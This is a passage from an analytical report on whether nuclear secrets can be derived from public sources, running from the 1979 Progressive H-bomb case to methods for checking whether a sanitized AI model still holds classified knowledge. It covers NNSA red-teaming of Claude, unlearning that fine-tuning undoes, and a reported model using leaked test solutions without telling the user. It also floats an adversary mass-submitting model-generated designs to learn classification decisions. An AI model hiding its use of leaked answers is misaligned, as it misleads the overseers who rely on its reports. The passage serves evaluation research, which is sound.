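The government then dropped its case against *The Progressive*, saying that the letter had already revealed the secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, had heard arguments three days before the letter appeared and had not yet ruled. Its October 1 entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) reads only "dismissed", with no opinion. Morland's article came out in the November issue, after a court order had blocked it for more than six months.

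Hansen had not seen Morland's article, so his letter looks like an independent derivation, and it supported the magazine's claim that others could find the same thing. But he did not start under the same conditions as Morland, and after March 1979 nobody could. By August, Hansen knew, as everyone did, that an amateur had succeeded. He had also been able to read months of press coverage, and a Livermore physicist had sent him a letter in which the Argonne group explained what the government's own filings gave away. His design was not as good as Morland's.

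### Bethe and Kidder on what a reader could deduce

The most careful discussion of derivability in the case took place outside court. In April 1979 Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapon designer who supported the magazine, wrote to Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate whose statement for the government had impressed Warren. By the end of the summer they had exchanged ten letters, three of them classified, and none went into the court record. Kidder told Morland about the letters twenty years later and had the classified ones declassified. *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder correspondence* (Morland, 2002) contains the full set.

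Kidder sent Bethe eight exhibits, including a trade magazine report, a science magazine article and an encyclopedia entry. The two men largely agreed about what each published item said on its own, but disagreed about what a reader would learn from all of them together. Kidder's argument had four steps, and Bethe resisted some more strongly than others.

Kidder began by assuming that any government seriously interested in hydrogen bombs, and already able to build an ordinary atomic bomb, would set up a competent study group, since it would have good physicists available. Bethe accepted this for some countries, but added that many capable governments were not interested in hydrogen bombs and that the article might make them interested.

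Kidder added that such a group would thoroughly search the published work in a neighboring field of civilian research, possibly by computer. Bethe doubted it, remarking that the most creative scientists do not usually read very much, least of all semi-scientific magazines. He thought it unclear whether weapons scientists in the countries that worried him had ever put the two magazine articles together. Kidder thought this inconsistent, because the government's own witnesses had sworn that the secret was enormously important, and it was odd to assume that a foreign government would look for it haphazardly.

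Next, Kidder estimated that a systematic search would have no chance of missing the articles. They would also stand out because they discussed material that they described as classified. Bethe suggested that the search might not take place, but he never really contested that it would find the articles.

Kidder saw no chance that a competent group with the articles side by side would fail to deduce the principle. Bethe had written that a reader would have to be "very astute" to make the connection. Bethe pointed out that a scholarly paper among the exhibits discussed a physical effect that he and his colleagues at Los Alamos had known about during the war, and that it had not given any of them the idea. He also cited France, which had excellent nuclear scientists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, yet by his count took ten years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear one.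 (France's first atomic test was in 1960, so it took about eight.) Kidder answered that the French delay could have had technical or political causes, and that the French had done their work before the most revealing articles appeared.

In his last letter, an undated handwritten note, Bethe wrote that he still disagreed about the French, but that "on exhibits 3 and 5, you are right." Kidder believes that Bethe was conceding that the secret had been in print for years. The note can also be read more narrowly, because Kidder's previous letter had made two specific corrections. It pointed out that the science magazine, though vague itself, cited an explicit journal paper, and that the drawings in the encyclopedia entry showed something the government's own guide listed as secret. By accepting these corrections, Bethe accepted that getting from the published sources to the secret took far fewer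 steps than he had thought, and less astuteness for a reader who followed a footnote, though he did not say that anyone had done it.

One of Kidder's exhibits came close to showing that outsiders had derived a classified idea themselves. In a 1977 letter to Washington, Livermore's classification officer reported that uncleared scientists at a German institute had explicitly described such an idea to Kidder and knew it was classified. Kidder believed that researchers in Japan and Canada had it too. Evidence that outsiders have derived something is far more useful to a reviewer than an expert's opinion that they could. But Kidder thought the Germans had probably got the idea from a Soviet scientist's public talk in 1976. Bethe called the letter relevant, but described it as a slow leak compared with the "blow-out" of Morland's article.

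Bethe also had an argument for secrecy that held even if the principle could be deduced. He saw secrecy as the first line of a defense in depth, to be held as long as possible. He worried less about West Germany or Japan, which could find the principle but did not want the bomb, than about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not quite find it alone. He also doubted that their agents could repeat Morland's research, since American weapons plants would not have let them in. Kidder answered that a country would still need a series of nuclear tests, and that the serious political consequences of testing would deter it far more than ignorance of the principle. Events since then fit Kidder's view somewhat better. Wellerstein writes that no country without hydrogen bombs in 1979 developed them during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel,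 though that may only mean that few countries wanted them.

### When the searcher is a model

Kidder and Bethe reached different conclusions because they had different readers in mind. Kidder is probably right if the reader is a well-staffed team that reads everything, and Bethe is probably right if the reader is a brilliant physicist who seldom opens a magazine. Calling a fact derivable makes little sense without saying who would derive it, from which sources, in how much time and with what help.

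Kidder's steps can be written as a product, *f* × *d*, where *f* is the chance that a searcher finds all the necessary pieces and *d* is the chance that a searcher who has them draws the right conclusion. Kidder set both at 1. If both are 0.3, to use invented numbers for Bethe's view, a single searcher succeeds with probability 0.09. But whether something is derivable also depends on how many people try. If ten searchers work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 percent.

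A large language model removes most of Bethe's doubts about *f*. It has trained on trade magazines, encyclopedias and journal papers, and it can now do Kidder's computerized search in minutes if its operator connects it to a library. Nobody can protect a secret any longer by hoping that a knowledgeable person will miss a revealing article.

That leaves *d*, where a model's broad training helps less than it might seem. A model trained on two articles may answer correctly about each and still not connect them until a user's question brings them together. Its training data also includes many wrong claims about nuclear weapons, so it has to tell the relevant ideas from the rest, which is the problem Warren described. At wartime Los Alamos, some of the best physicists alive knew a relevant fact and did not see its use. A model that can calculate has an advantage over someone who only reads, because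 it can discard candidates that don't work. The size of *d* should be measured for each particular model.

An operator can easily ask a model the same question a thousand times, but the attempts are not independent in the way that ten national laboratories are. If the model has misunderstood something, it may make the same mistake in every answer. If it gives a thousand different answers and one is right, the user still has to know which. Warren's remark about asking the right questions also applies to users. A physicist who already knows the secret can lead a model to it one question at a time, and the transcript will look like a derivation.

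The principle of the hydrogen bomb is no longer a useful test of whether a model can piece together a secret from public sources, as Morland did. Wellerstein notes that descriptions of it now appear in children's schoolbooks and all over the internet, so a current model that explains it was most likely trained on an explanation. A reviewer would need to test for a conclusion that is still missing from the public text the model trained on.

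### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

When the Argonne physicists read Morland's draft, they could not tell whether it was right, and neither could a foreign weapons scientist without secret information of his own. Then, to persuade Warren during the lawsuit that the article was dangerous, government experts swore in public statements that it correctly described the essential design of American weapons, despite its errors. DeVolpi and colleagues write that nobody could have deduced this from public information. They considered the article almost worthless to another country without that confirmation.

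Before the lawsuit, a reader with ten plausible designs might have found them about equally likely, and testing them would have cost a fortune. Once officials had sworn that one was essentially correct, that reader could rule out the other nine by reading a newspaper. Kidder thought the government had done much to spoil its own case by validating the article so quickly and by letting the world know that an economics graduate had found the secret. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, asks whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress the drawings.

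The confirmation was not entirely accurate. Kidder complained that one government expert had claimed far too much. He said Morland's drawing shared almost nothing with American strategic weapons except the basic principle, and was more likely to mislead a designer than to help one. A reader who trusted the official reaction would have learned that the broad idea was right, but might also have believed some wrong details.

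In April 1979 the Argonne group wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to warn him that the government's public statements were confirming secret information. After several weeks his staff passed the letter to the Energy Department, which classified it and in effect confirmed the information again. The student newspaper that later tried to print Hansen's letter published this one.

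The government's sealed filings were a further risk. According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the end of the case, government lawyers asked the court to protect the filings because some of the material in them was more sensitive than Morland's article. This risk is hard to avoid, because an expert who explains exactly what is dangerous in a flawed account has to write down the correct one.

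Hansen's contest took the idea furthest by using the department's classification decisions to grade designs. Someone with a capable model could do this on a much larger scale by generating thousands of variations on a design, submitting them for review and noting which ones the department classified. The department could withhold this feedback by giving one answer for the whole subject, as its "no comment" policy recommends.

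Silence also has drawbacks. Bethe asked whether the government should let anyone publish a major military secret for fear that objecting would draw attention to it, and he called that prospect intolerable. Kidder answered that the government should act if it could show that the information was both important and secret. He thought that if it was likely to lose, it would have done better to allow publication without comment. The department took roughly that course with Kenneth Ford's book in 2015.

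### A ruling that no higher court reviewed

Opinions differ on whether the case set a precedent. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions about classification. DeVolpi and colleagues thought in 1981 that the precedent had yet to be set. A government lawyer could certainly cite the opinion, because it is a reasoned decision by a federal judge that the Atomic Energy Act covers a magazine article, that the Act is not unconstitutionally vague, and that an author's work in selecting and combining public facts can help turn them into material the government may stop from being published.

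Other judges would not have to follow Warren's ruling. He was a trial judge deciding on a temporary order, for which the government needed to show only a reasonable likelihood that it would win. He relied on written statements, without hearing the experts cross-examined. The Supreme Court declined an early request to step in, with two justices dissenting, and the appeals court never ruled. On appeal, the government also argued more broadly that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all, but no court decided that question. By dropping the case, the government avoided a possible defeat and kept its claim that privately derived nuclear information is born secret.

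Warren found that some of the article's concepts were missing from the public literature, so he could grant the injunction without deciding whether information is secret when every part of it is public and the combination is obvious. A company defending a model trained only on public text would try to show that its case was the one he left open. The government would reply, as it did in 1979, that the combination was new and had taken skill.

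## Building a comparison model that never saw the classified data

The experts in the *Progressive* case could offer only opinions on what someone without the secret files could have worked out. With a model, a laboratory can come much closer to testing this by training a baseline in the same way but without the classified data. The baseline approximates what the sanitized model would have been if it had never seen the secrets. If the approximation is poor, it will mislead the reviewer however good the questions are.

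### Measuring what one document adds

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, worked out how to measure what a model gains from a single document:

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*), where *S* contains *x*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*), where *S* does not contain *x*]

Here *x* is the document, *S* is a random part of a large collection of text, and *A* is the training procedure, so *A*(*S*) is the model that results from training on *S*. *M* is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. E is the average over many random choices of *S* and many training runs. The first term is the average score of models trained on the document, and the second is the average score of models trained without it.

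Suppose that models trained on the foundry's memo about salt water correctly guess 90 percent of its tokens on average, and models that never saw it guess 35 percent. The memo's score is the difference, 0.55. For a memo recommending 21 percent tin, a figure that can nearly be worked out from published handbooks, the averages might be 90 and 84 percent, for a score of 0.06. Someone who tested only models trained on both memos would see no difference between the two memos.

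Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues took about two million documents from each of three collections: news stories, general web pages and Wikipedia articles. For each collection, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so they could use the same 400 models for every document in that collection.

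An article printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Notices about stock options, written from a template, scored under 0.04 because a model that had not trained on one notice had usually trained on others almost like it. Some garbled texts also scored low because even the models that had trained on them could not predict them. Among documents with near-copies in the collection, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39).

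If fifty classified test reports contain the same secret, each report will score close to zero, because a model trained without one report can still learn the secret from the other forty-nine. The reviewer therefore has to treat the whole classified collection as *x* and leave it out of the baseline's training.

The reviewer also needs a different *M*. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) distinguishes reproducing a text exactly from recalling its facts in other words. Token prediction measures exact reproduction, but the reviewer is looking for recalled facts, so the score has to depend on the content of answers to probe questions.

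### A cheaper test and what it misses

Nobody is going to train 400 large models for one review. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only the model under review. They split a passage from the training data into an opening *p* and a continuation *s*, and count the passage as memorized if it meets two conditions:

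P(*s* | *p*) > *m* and P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*) > *n*

P(*s* | *p*) is the probability that the model continues *p* with exactly *s*. P(*s*) is the average probability that it produces *s* after openings drawn at random from the training data. The tester sets the thresholds *m* and *n*. The second condition removes phrases that the model tends to produce after almost any opening. If a model continues "cool the bell in" with "salt water at 11 degrees" 20 percent of the time, and continues random openings that way once in 100,000 times, the ratio is 20,000. A common phrase such as "the United States of America" has a much lower ratio.

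To check the test against counterfactual memorization, Tiwari and colleagues took 50 passages from Wikipedia text and retrained a small model without each one. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is high enough for ranking passages but too low for one measure to replace the other. When they applied the test to two families of larger models, Llama and OPT, between 55 and 90 percent of the passages that older methods would classify as memorized failed it. Even in a set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40 percent were common wording. A model may therefore reproduce a sentence from a secret report word for word without having memorized it.

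The test has a serious gap for a nuclear review because it separates specific answers from common phrases, while the reviewer has to separate secret answers from derivable ones, and those are often equally specific. For example, a model will continue "the capital of Mongolia is" with "Ulaanbaatar" almost every time and will hardly ever produce that name after a random opening. The ratio is enormous, even though the fact is public. The same is true of a number that the model has calculated correctly from public physics. Tiwari and colleagues also tested the method only on models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The test could still help a reviewer choose which passages to look at first.

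### Why the model's own behavior is not proof

A related family of methods, membership inference, looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular text, usually an unexpectedly low error when predicting it. Authors and publishers who suspect that a company trained on their work have shown interest in these methods. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that they can't provide convincing evidence, because nobody can tell how often they wrongly flag a model that wasn't trained on the text. Measuring this would require models that are just like the one in question but were never trained on the text. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

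Researchers have tried several substitutes for those missing models, and Zhang, Das and colleagues reject each one. Some researchers compare the suspect text with articles published after the model's training data ended. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may predict them worse for that reason alone. Others compare articles from just before and just after the cutoff date, which works only for texts published near that date and depends on the developer having reported it accurately, which may not be the case.

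A third group compares a published text with drafts that the author never released. Zhang, Das and colleagues use Harry Potter to show a problem with this comparison. Even if J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne, a model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles use the name so often.

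A more basic difficulty is that the accuser can examine only one model. In the paper's example, half of all training runs happen to produce a model that predicts the suspect text well without having trained on it, but no run does this for any other text. Testing the method on thousands of other texts would therefore give a false-alarm rate of zero, although the true rate for the suspect text is 50 percent.

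Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the methods also tend to flag texts that closely resemble those a model trained on. This is a problem at a weapons laboratory, where the same people may write a secret report and an unclassified conference paper on similar subjects.

A laboratory reviewing its own model is in a much better position than a novelist suing an AI company, because it knows what the model was trained on and can train another without the classified files. It can also plant canaries in the data before training, which is one of the few kinds of evidence that Zhang, Das and colleagues accept. A laboratory that has lost its training records has almost none of these advantages.

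### A full twin

The most faithful baseline is a second model with the same design, the same public text and the same amount of training, but no classified data. No weapons laboratory has published such a pair. The nearest public example is in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text with documents related to biological threats removed. Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models were trained on some documents twice to make up for those removed.

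The strongest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself:

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all four options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
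| Each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | varies |

On the multiple-choice test, the filtered model scored about 10 points above random guessing even without the removed documents, because it knew general biology, had seen documents the filter missed and could spot likely answers. The unfiltered model scored less than 8 points higher than this filtered twin, and only that difference can be credited to the removed documents. Without the twin, someone might have compared the unfiltered model with random guessing and credited the documents with 18 points.

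O'Brien and colleagues also treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted subjects. On ordinary tests, it hid the knowledge about as well as filtering did. They then trained both kinds of model a little further on Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with biological threats. The circuit-broken model soon recovered its knowledge, but the filtered models did not. A sanitized model can therefore match its baseline on the first test and still contain the secrets, so the reviewer should give both models the same harmless extra training and test them again.

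A full twin is expensive to train, so most reviews will have to use a cheaper substitute. Each of these models took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and by the same formula (8.32 × weights × tokens), a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 280 times as many. A laboratory that had already paid for a full twin might release it instead of the sanitized model, unless the sanitized model had kept a useful, harmless skill that the twin lacked.

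| Baseline | Cost | Likeness to the reviewed model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from before the classified training | Storage | High | Lacks any general skill gained later |
| Twin with extra unclassified physics | Repeats only the last stage of training | High | The substitute text may be a poor match |
| Smaller twins | A fraction of a full run | Fair | Results may not extend to a large model |
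| Other companies' models | Fees and a secure installation | Low | Different training; may refuse to answer |
| Model limited to text before a certain date | A full run on less text | Low | Can test only facts that officials chose to release |

### The saved checkpoint and the physics twin

A laboratory probably won't train a model from scratch. Chandler's builders started mainly from Meta's Llama models and trained them further on laboratory data. If a classified project works the same way, the obvious baseline is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from just before the classified training. It costs almost nothing to keep and shares nearly all of the reviewed model's training history. But it is only useful if someone saved it and it was never trained on classified data. The NNSA wants to retrain its models regularly, so a checkpoint from before the latest round may already contain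 classified information from earlier rounds. If engineers mixed classified files into the training from the start, no clean checkpoint exists.

The checkpoint is also likely to make the sanitized model appear to retain more classified knowledge than it does. Months of training on technical reports can make a model better at reading tables, converting units and carrying out long calculations, and those abilities will raise its score on questions whose answers were never in the reports. O'Brien and colleagues saw this kind of effect when they trained filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong. They expected the models' scores to fall, but the scores often rose. False papers can't teach correct facts, and the researchers suspect that training on text that resembled biology writing had made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test.

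A physics twin corrects for the general skill a model gains during classified training. Engineers make one by training the saved checkpoint on unclassified physics and engineering text, with the same number of tokens and the same settings as the classified training. Suppose the sanitized model answers 62 percent of the probe questions, the checkpoint 45 percent and the physics twin 58 percent. General skill would then account for 13 of the 17 points between the checkpoint and the sanitized model, leaving 4 points that could come from classified knowledge.

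The comparison depends on how well the substitute text matches the classified files it replaces. Public papers are more polished than internal reports, contain fewer failed experiments and cover different subjects. If the twin learns less general skill from the substitute than it would have from the classified files, it will score too low, and some of the sanitized model's general skill will look like residual classified knowledge. The laboratory's own unclassified reports are probably the closest match, provided a classifier has checked them first.

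Sanitizing may also remove some ordinary physics from a model, which would lower its score and hide residual classified knowledge. Ideally the engineers would sanitize the baseline the same way, but unlearning uses questions about the secret material, and training on them would contaminate the baseline. A reasonable compromise is to test the unlearning method on a harmless subject of similar difficulty, measure how much related knowledge it removes, and allow for that loss in the comparison.

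### Smaller twins

If a full-size twin costs too much, the laboratory could train pairs of smaller models, one in each pair with the classified data and one without, and extrapolate the trend to the full-size model. A model with a tenth of the weights costs about a tenth as much to train on the same number of tokens.

The trend may curve upward, however. If a question takes five correct steps in a row, a small model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time will answer it correctly 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵), and a larger model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time will answer it correctly 17 percent of the time. A straight line through those results predicts about 35 percent for a model two sizes up, but if that model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it will score 59 percent. The reviewer would then have set the baseline 24 points too low and mistaken ordinary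 reasoning for leftover classified knowledge.

The effect of the classified data also changes with model size. Tiwari and colleagues found that larger models reproduced more of their training text, but that common wording generally made up a growing share of what they reproduced. Smaller comparison models are better for finding out which kinds of questions the classified data affects than for predicting a large model's score.

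### Other companies' models and the NNSA tests

Commercial frontier models are already built, and some are more capable than anything a laboratory would train. If one that has never trained on classified data gives a suspicious answer without help, that is strong evidence that the answer is available from public sources. The reviewer should ask the company whether its model has trained on classified data, because the Pentagon's contracts include data-exchange provisions.

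If no commercial model gives the answer, the reviewer learns much less. The models differ in their training data and strengths. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several developers say they filter harmful material out of their training text, so their models may lack information that is in the public record. Companies also train models to refuse questions about nuclear weapons, and a refusal can't serve as a baseline answer. The reviewer would need a version without those guardrails, running on a classified computer.

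The NNSA has had a similar arrangement. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA specialists began trying to get Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information in April 2024, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same way. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It did not disclose what the testers found.

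In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts Claude's conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic says the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with the company. In a test on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms, but in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

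Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the project security theater. The institute summarizes her view as being that a model like Claude is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is moot if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. She made these remarks in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an October 2025 article by the journalist Matthew Gault.

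Khlaaf is right that the published figures don't show that Claude knew anything dangerous. They measure how well a program recognizes a worrying conversation, not whether the model could have answered correctly. But her argument goes too far if it means that a model without secret files cannot produce secrets. Morland had no secret files either, and a model that can do physics may reach conclusions nobody has published. Only the unpublished test results could show how far Claude got.

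Those results would be very useful to a reviewer because the tests met the requirements for a baseline: people with clearances, who knew the right answers, questioned a model that had presumably learned its physics from public text. But a 2024 model's scores would badly understate what current models can derive, so the NNSA would have to repeat the tests with each generation. It might not be able to work with Anthropic again, because Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported in March that President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology.

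### Models that stop at a date

With all of these baselines, the reviewer still has to guess how much a model can derive when the answer is missing from its training data. Researchers could measure this directly by training a date-limited model only on text written before, say, 1990, and asking it about facts that the government declassified in 1995. If the model works out the facts, they were derivable in 1990 for a model of that ability. The answers are public now, so the researchers could do this work publicly.

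Keeping later text out of the training data is hard, because a scanned book from 1970 may have an introduction from 2005, and web pages rarely show when they were last edited. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that even current models' official cutoff dates are unreliable, because developers sometimes update a model without changing the date and may use newer text in the later stages of training. A date-limited model also has much less text to learn from, so it will probably be weaker than the model under review, and its failures will be weak evidence of what a stronger model could do.

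Testing the model on declassified facts also introduces a bias. The Energy Department is more likely to declassify something that is already widely known or readily apparent, so the facts it has released are probably easier to derive than those it still protects. A model that worked out 30 percent of the declassified facts would probably work out a smaller share of the secret ones. If the reviewer applied the 30 percent figure to the secret facts, some leftover secrets would be mistaken for derivable knowledge.

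### People who worked from public sources

The oldest baselines are human. Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, tested how easily another country could design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience took part, never more than two at a time. After about two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

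The participants started without the secrets, but when they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing and experienced weapons staff calculated the likely result. This suited Livermore's question, because a foreign government could have run real experiments. But the staff's help contaminated the exercise as a test of what can be derived from public documents alone. A reviewer who lets a baseline model check its ideas with a cleared expert will contaminate the comparison in the same way.

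John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton undergraduate, had less time and less help. He wrote his design as a term paper under Freeman Dyson, a physicist who knew classified information and had told him he would not reveal any. Phillips got an A and the government took an interest, but both are weak evidence that the design would have worked, and nobody tested it. His case shows that a student could find and combine a surprising amount of public material in a few months.

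These cases are useful for the legal question of whether something is "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers". A fact that two young physicists worked out in the 1960s would be hard to describe as beyond such observers today. But a reviewer cannot use these cases to determine what a particular model would know.

### Leaks in the baseline's training data

A baseline model may reproduce a secret only because someone leaked it, which could happen if copies of the Los Alamos library reports had ended up online. The answer would still count as derivable knowledge, since the leaked copy is a public source. But the reviewer might conclude that the model had worked out the answer, and then assume that it could also work out related secrets that nobody has leaked.

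The baseline's public training data should also end on the same date as the sanitized model's. Suppose the sanitized model's public data ends in December 2025, and the former foundry employee posts the furnace time of 47 minutes in March 2026. A newer baseline could have learned the figure from the post, but the sanitized model could only have learned it from the foundry's files. If both give the right answer, the reviewer may clear a model that still contains classified information.

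Engineers could try to filter leaks out of the baseline's training data. In one test, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, although about 40 percent of what it flagged was harmless. For nuclear leaks, the keyword list would probably be classified, like any other record of which public claims are true. Deleting a leaked document also leaves in place what other people have written about it, as the Harry Potter example shows. Membership inference can't settle whether an outside company's model trained on the document either, because the reviewer would be in the same position as the novelist.

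### Differences between training runs

Two models trained on the same text will not give exactly the same answers, because their starting weights and the order of the documents are random. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues considered comparing two models that differed in a single document, and concluded that this randomness would obscure the document's effect. When they ranked documents by how strongly models had memorized them, the rankings from separate groups of models began to agree closely only at about 96 models per group. The effect of an entire classified collection should be much easier to detect than that of one document, but relying on a single baseline is still risky.

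If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between one sanitized model and one baseline has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. Using the average of nine baselines reduces this to √(3² + 3²/9), or about 3.2. More baselines can't bring it below 3, because there is only one sanitized model and its score may be high or low by chance. A 4-point gap like the one between the sanitized model and the physics twin would therefore be very weak evidence of a real difference.

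Starting all the physics twins from the same saved checkpoint helps because they then share most of their training history with the sanitized model and with each other. If the budget allows, the laboratory can also repeat the classified training and sanitizing several times on the classified network to see how much sanitized models vary.

Single answers vary more than total scores. If one physics twin in ten suggests 1.37 percent nickel, the laboratory could easily train five twins and never see that answer. The reviewer would then mistake it for a secret, even though a model that never saw the classified data can sometimes produce it.

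## Choosing test questions and reading the gap in scores

Once the laboratory has a baseline model, the reviewers give it and the sanitized model the same probe questions. These are test questions whose answers the reviewers already know and have graded by how publicly available they are. If the sanitized model scores higher, it may have retained classified knowledge, but it may also be better at physics or have guessed correctly by chance, or the baseline may have refused to answer. The choice of questions mostly determines how many of these explanations the reviewers can rule out.

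### Who can write the questions

AI companies are poorly placed to write questions that test for classified knowledge. In early 2025 OpenAI tested deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering and 87 harder ones that required expert knowledge and extra calculation. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, a nuclear security fellow at MIT wrote both sets. OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data, so a model could answer all 309 questions correctly without knowing any. OpenAI acknowledged that working without such information limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon.

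Anthropic does not run its own tests of its models' nuclear knowledge. According to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the NNSA tests the models and shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic to protect sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, held workshops with nuclear experts in 2025. Its *Research Update* (2026) reports that developers without realistic, detailed information about threats find it hard to design effective tests or decide what score should worry them. The workshops avoided this problem by studying the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials instead of weapons, but a reviewer whose model was trained on weapons data has to test what it knows about weapons.

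The question writers therefore need clearances and access to the files used in the classified training, so in practice they will be staff of the weapons laboratories or the NNSA. Axios reported that a 2024 memorandum from President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

The finished set of questions is classified. A question paired with its correct answer states the secret, and sometimes the question alone reveals it. A rival foundry that read "How cold is the salt water?" would know to stop experimenting with oil. The grades are sensitive too, because they record which public claims are true. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, testing of the classifier that sorts Claude's nuclear conversations was based on example prompts from the NNSA. Those were enough because the classifier only has to recognize a subject,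 but checking whether a model's answers are right requires the correct answers.

The reviewers also have to keep the questions from the engineers who sanitize the model. Otherwise the engineers could train the model to fail exactly those questions and leave everything else in place. The models shouldn't have access to the answer key either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes coding tasks in which the solution was in files the model could open. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time.

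### Grading what a reader could derive

For each question, graders decide whether a capable reader could reach the answer from public sources. They should finish before either model takes the test, because a grader who wants the sanitized model to pass will look harder for a public explanation after learning that it got a question right.

To support each grade, the grader lists the public sources, checks that they were published before the models' training cutoff, and writes out the steps from the sources to the answer. A four-point scale is probably enough. In the foundry example, the range for tin would get a 3 because it is published. The rim thickness would get a 2 because a standard calculation gives it. If the literature listed ten possible additives, the choice of nickel would get a 1 because a reader would need good judgment or luck to pick it. The salt water at 11 degrees would get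 a 0.

The graders know the answers, as the cleared experts in the *Progressive* case did, so the derivations look easier to them than they are. A grader who knows about the salt water will recall that swordsmiths have cooled blades in brine and that brine cools metal quickly, and the foundry's choice will seem almost inevitable. A reader who didn't know the answer would also have to consider air, sand, oil and plain water.

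One way to detect hindsight is to mix false answers with the true ones. Half the graders are told the true answer, that the foundry uses salt water, and half are told a false one, that it uses warm oil. All of them then judge how derivable the "secret" is. If the second group finds an equally convincing path to warm oil, the public sources don't lead to salt water. The graders must have clearances but never have worked on the subject, since anyone who had would recognize the false answer.

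A more expensive check is to give the questions without the answers to a few cleared physicists who are new to the subject, along with a library and several weeks to work. If the graders rated 40 questions as derivable and the physicists solve only 10, the graders were probably too generous, although a model may succeed where a few people with limited time fail. Grading too generously is more dangerous than grading too strictly, because it puts real secrets among the questions the reviewer expects the model to answer correctly.

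Classifying facts as derivable or underivable by whether the baseline gets them right would bias the comparison. The underivable group would then contain only questions the baseline got wrong. The baseline would score zero on that group by construction, and almost any other model would appear to retain classified knowledge.

### Four groups of questions

Suppose the reviewer puts 400 questions to both the sanitized model and a baseline, the checkpoint from before the classified training. The reviewer groups the questions by what could explain a correct answer, not by the answer's legal status.

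| Group of 100 questions | Bell example | Baseline correct | Sanitized correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published facts | Range for tin | 90 | 91 | 1 |
| Hard unclassified physics | Stress in a cooling bronze ring | 31 | 41 | 10 |
| Derivable secrets | Rim thickness | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Arbitrary details nobody could derive | Salt water at 11 degrees | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The questions about published facts mainly check that both models are working. If the sanitized model had scored 60 on them, the reviewer would suspect that it was refusing questions or that sanitizing had damaged its ordinary knowledge.

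The sanitized model scored 12 points higher than the baseline on derivable secrets and 10 points higher on hard physics questions whose answers are not secret. If the classified training improved its skill equally on both groups of questions, skill explains 10 of the 12 points, and the other 2 could come from residual knowledge.

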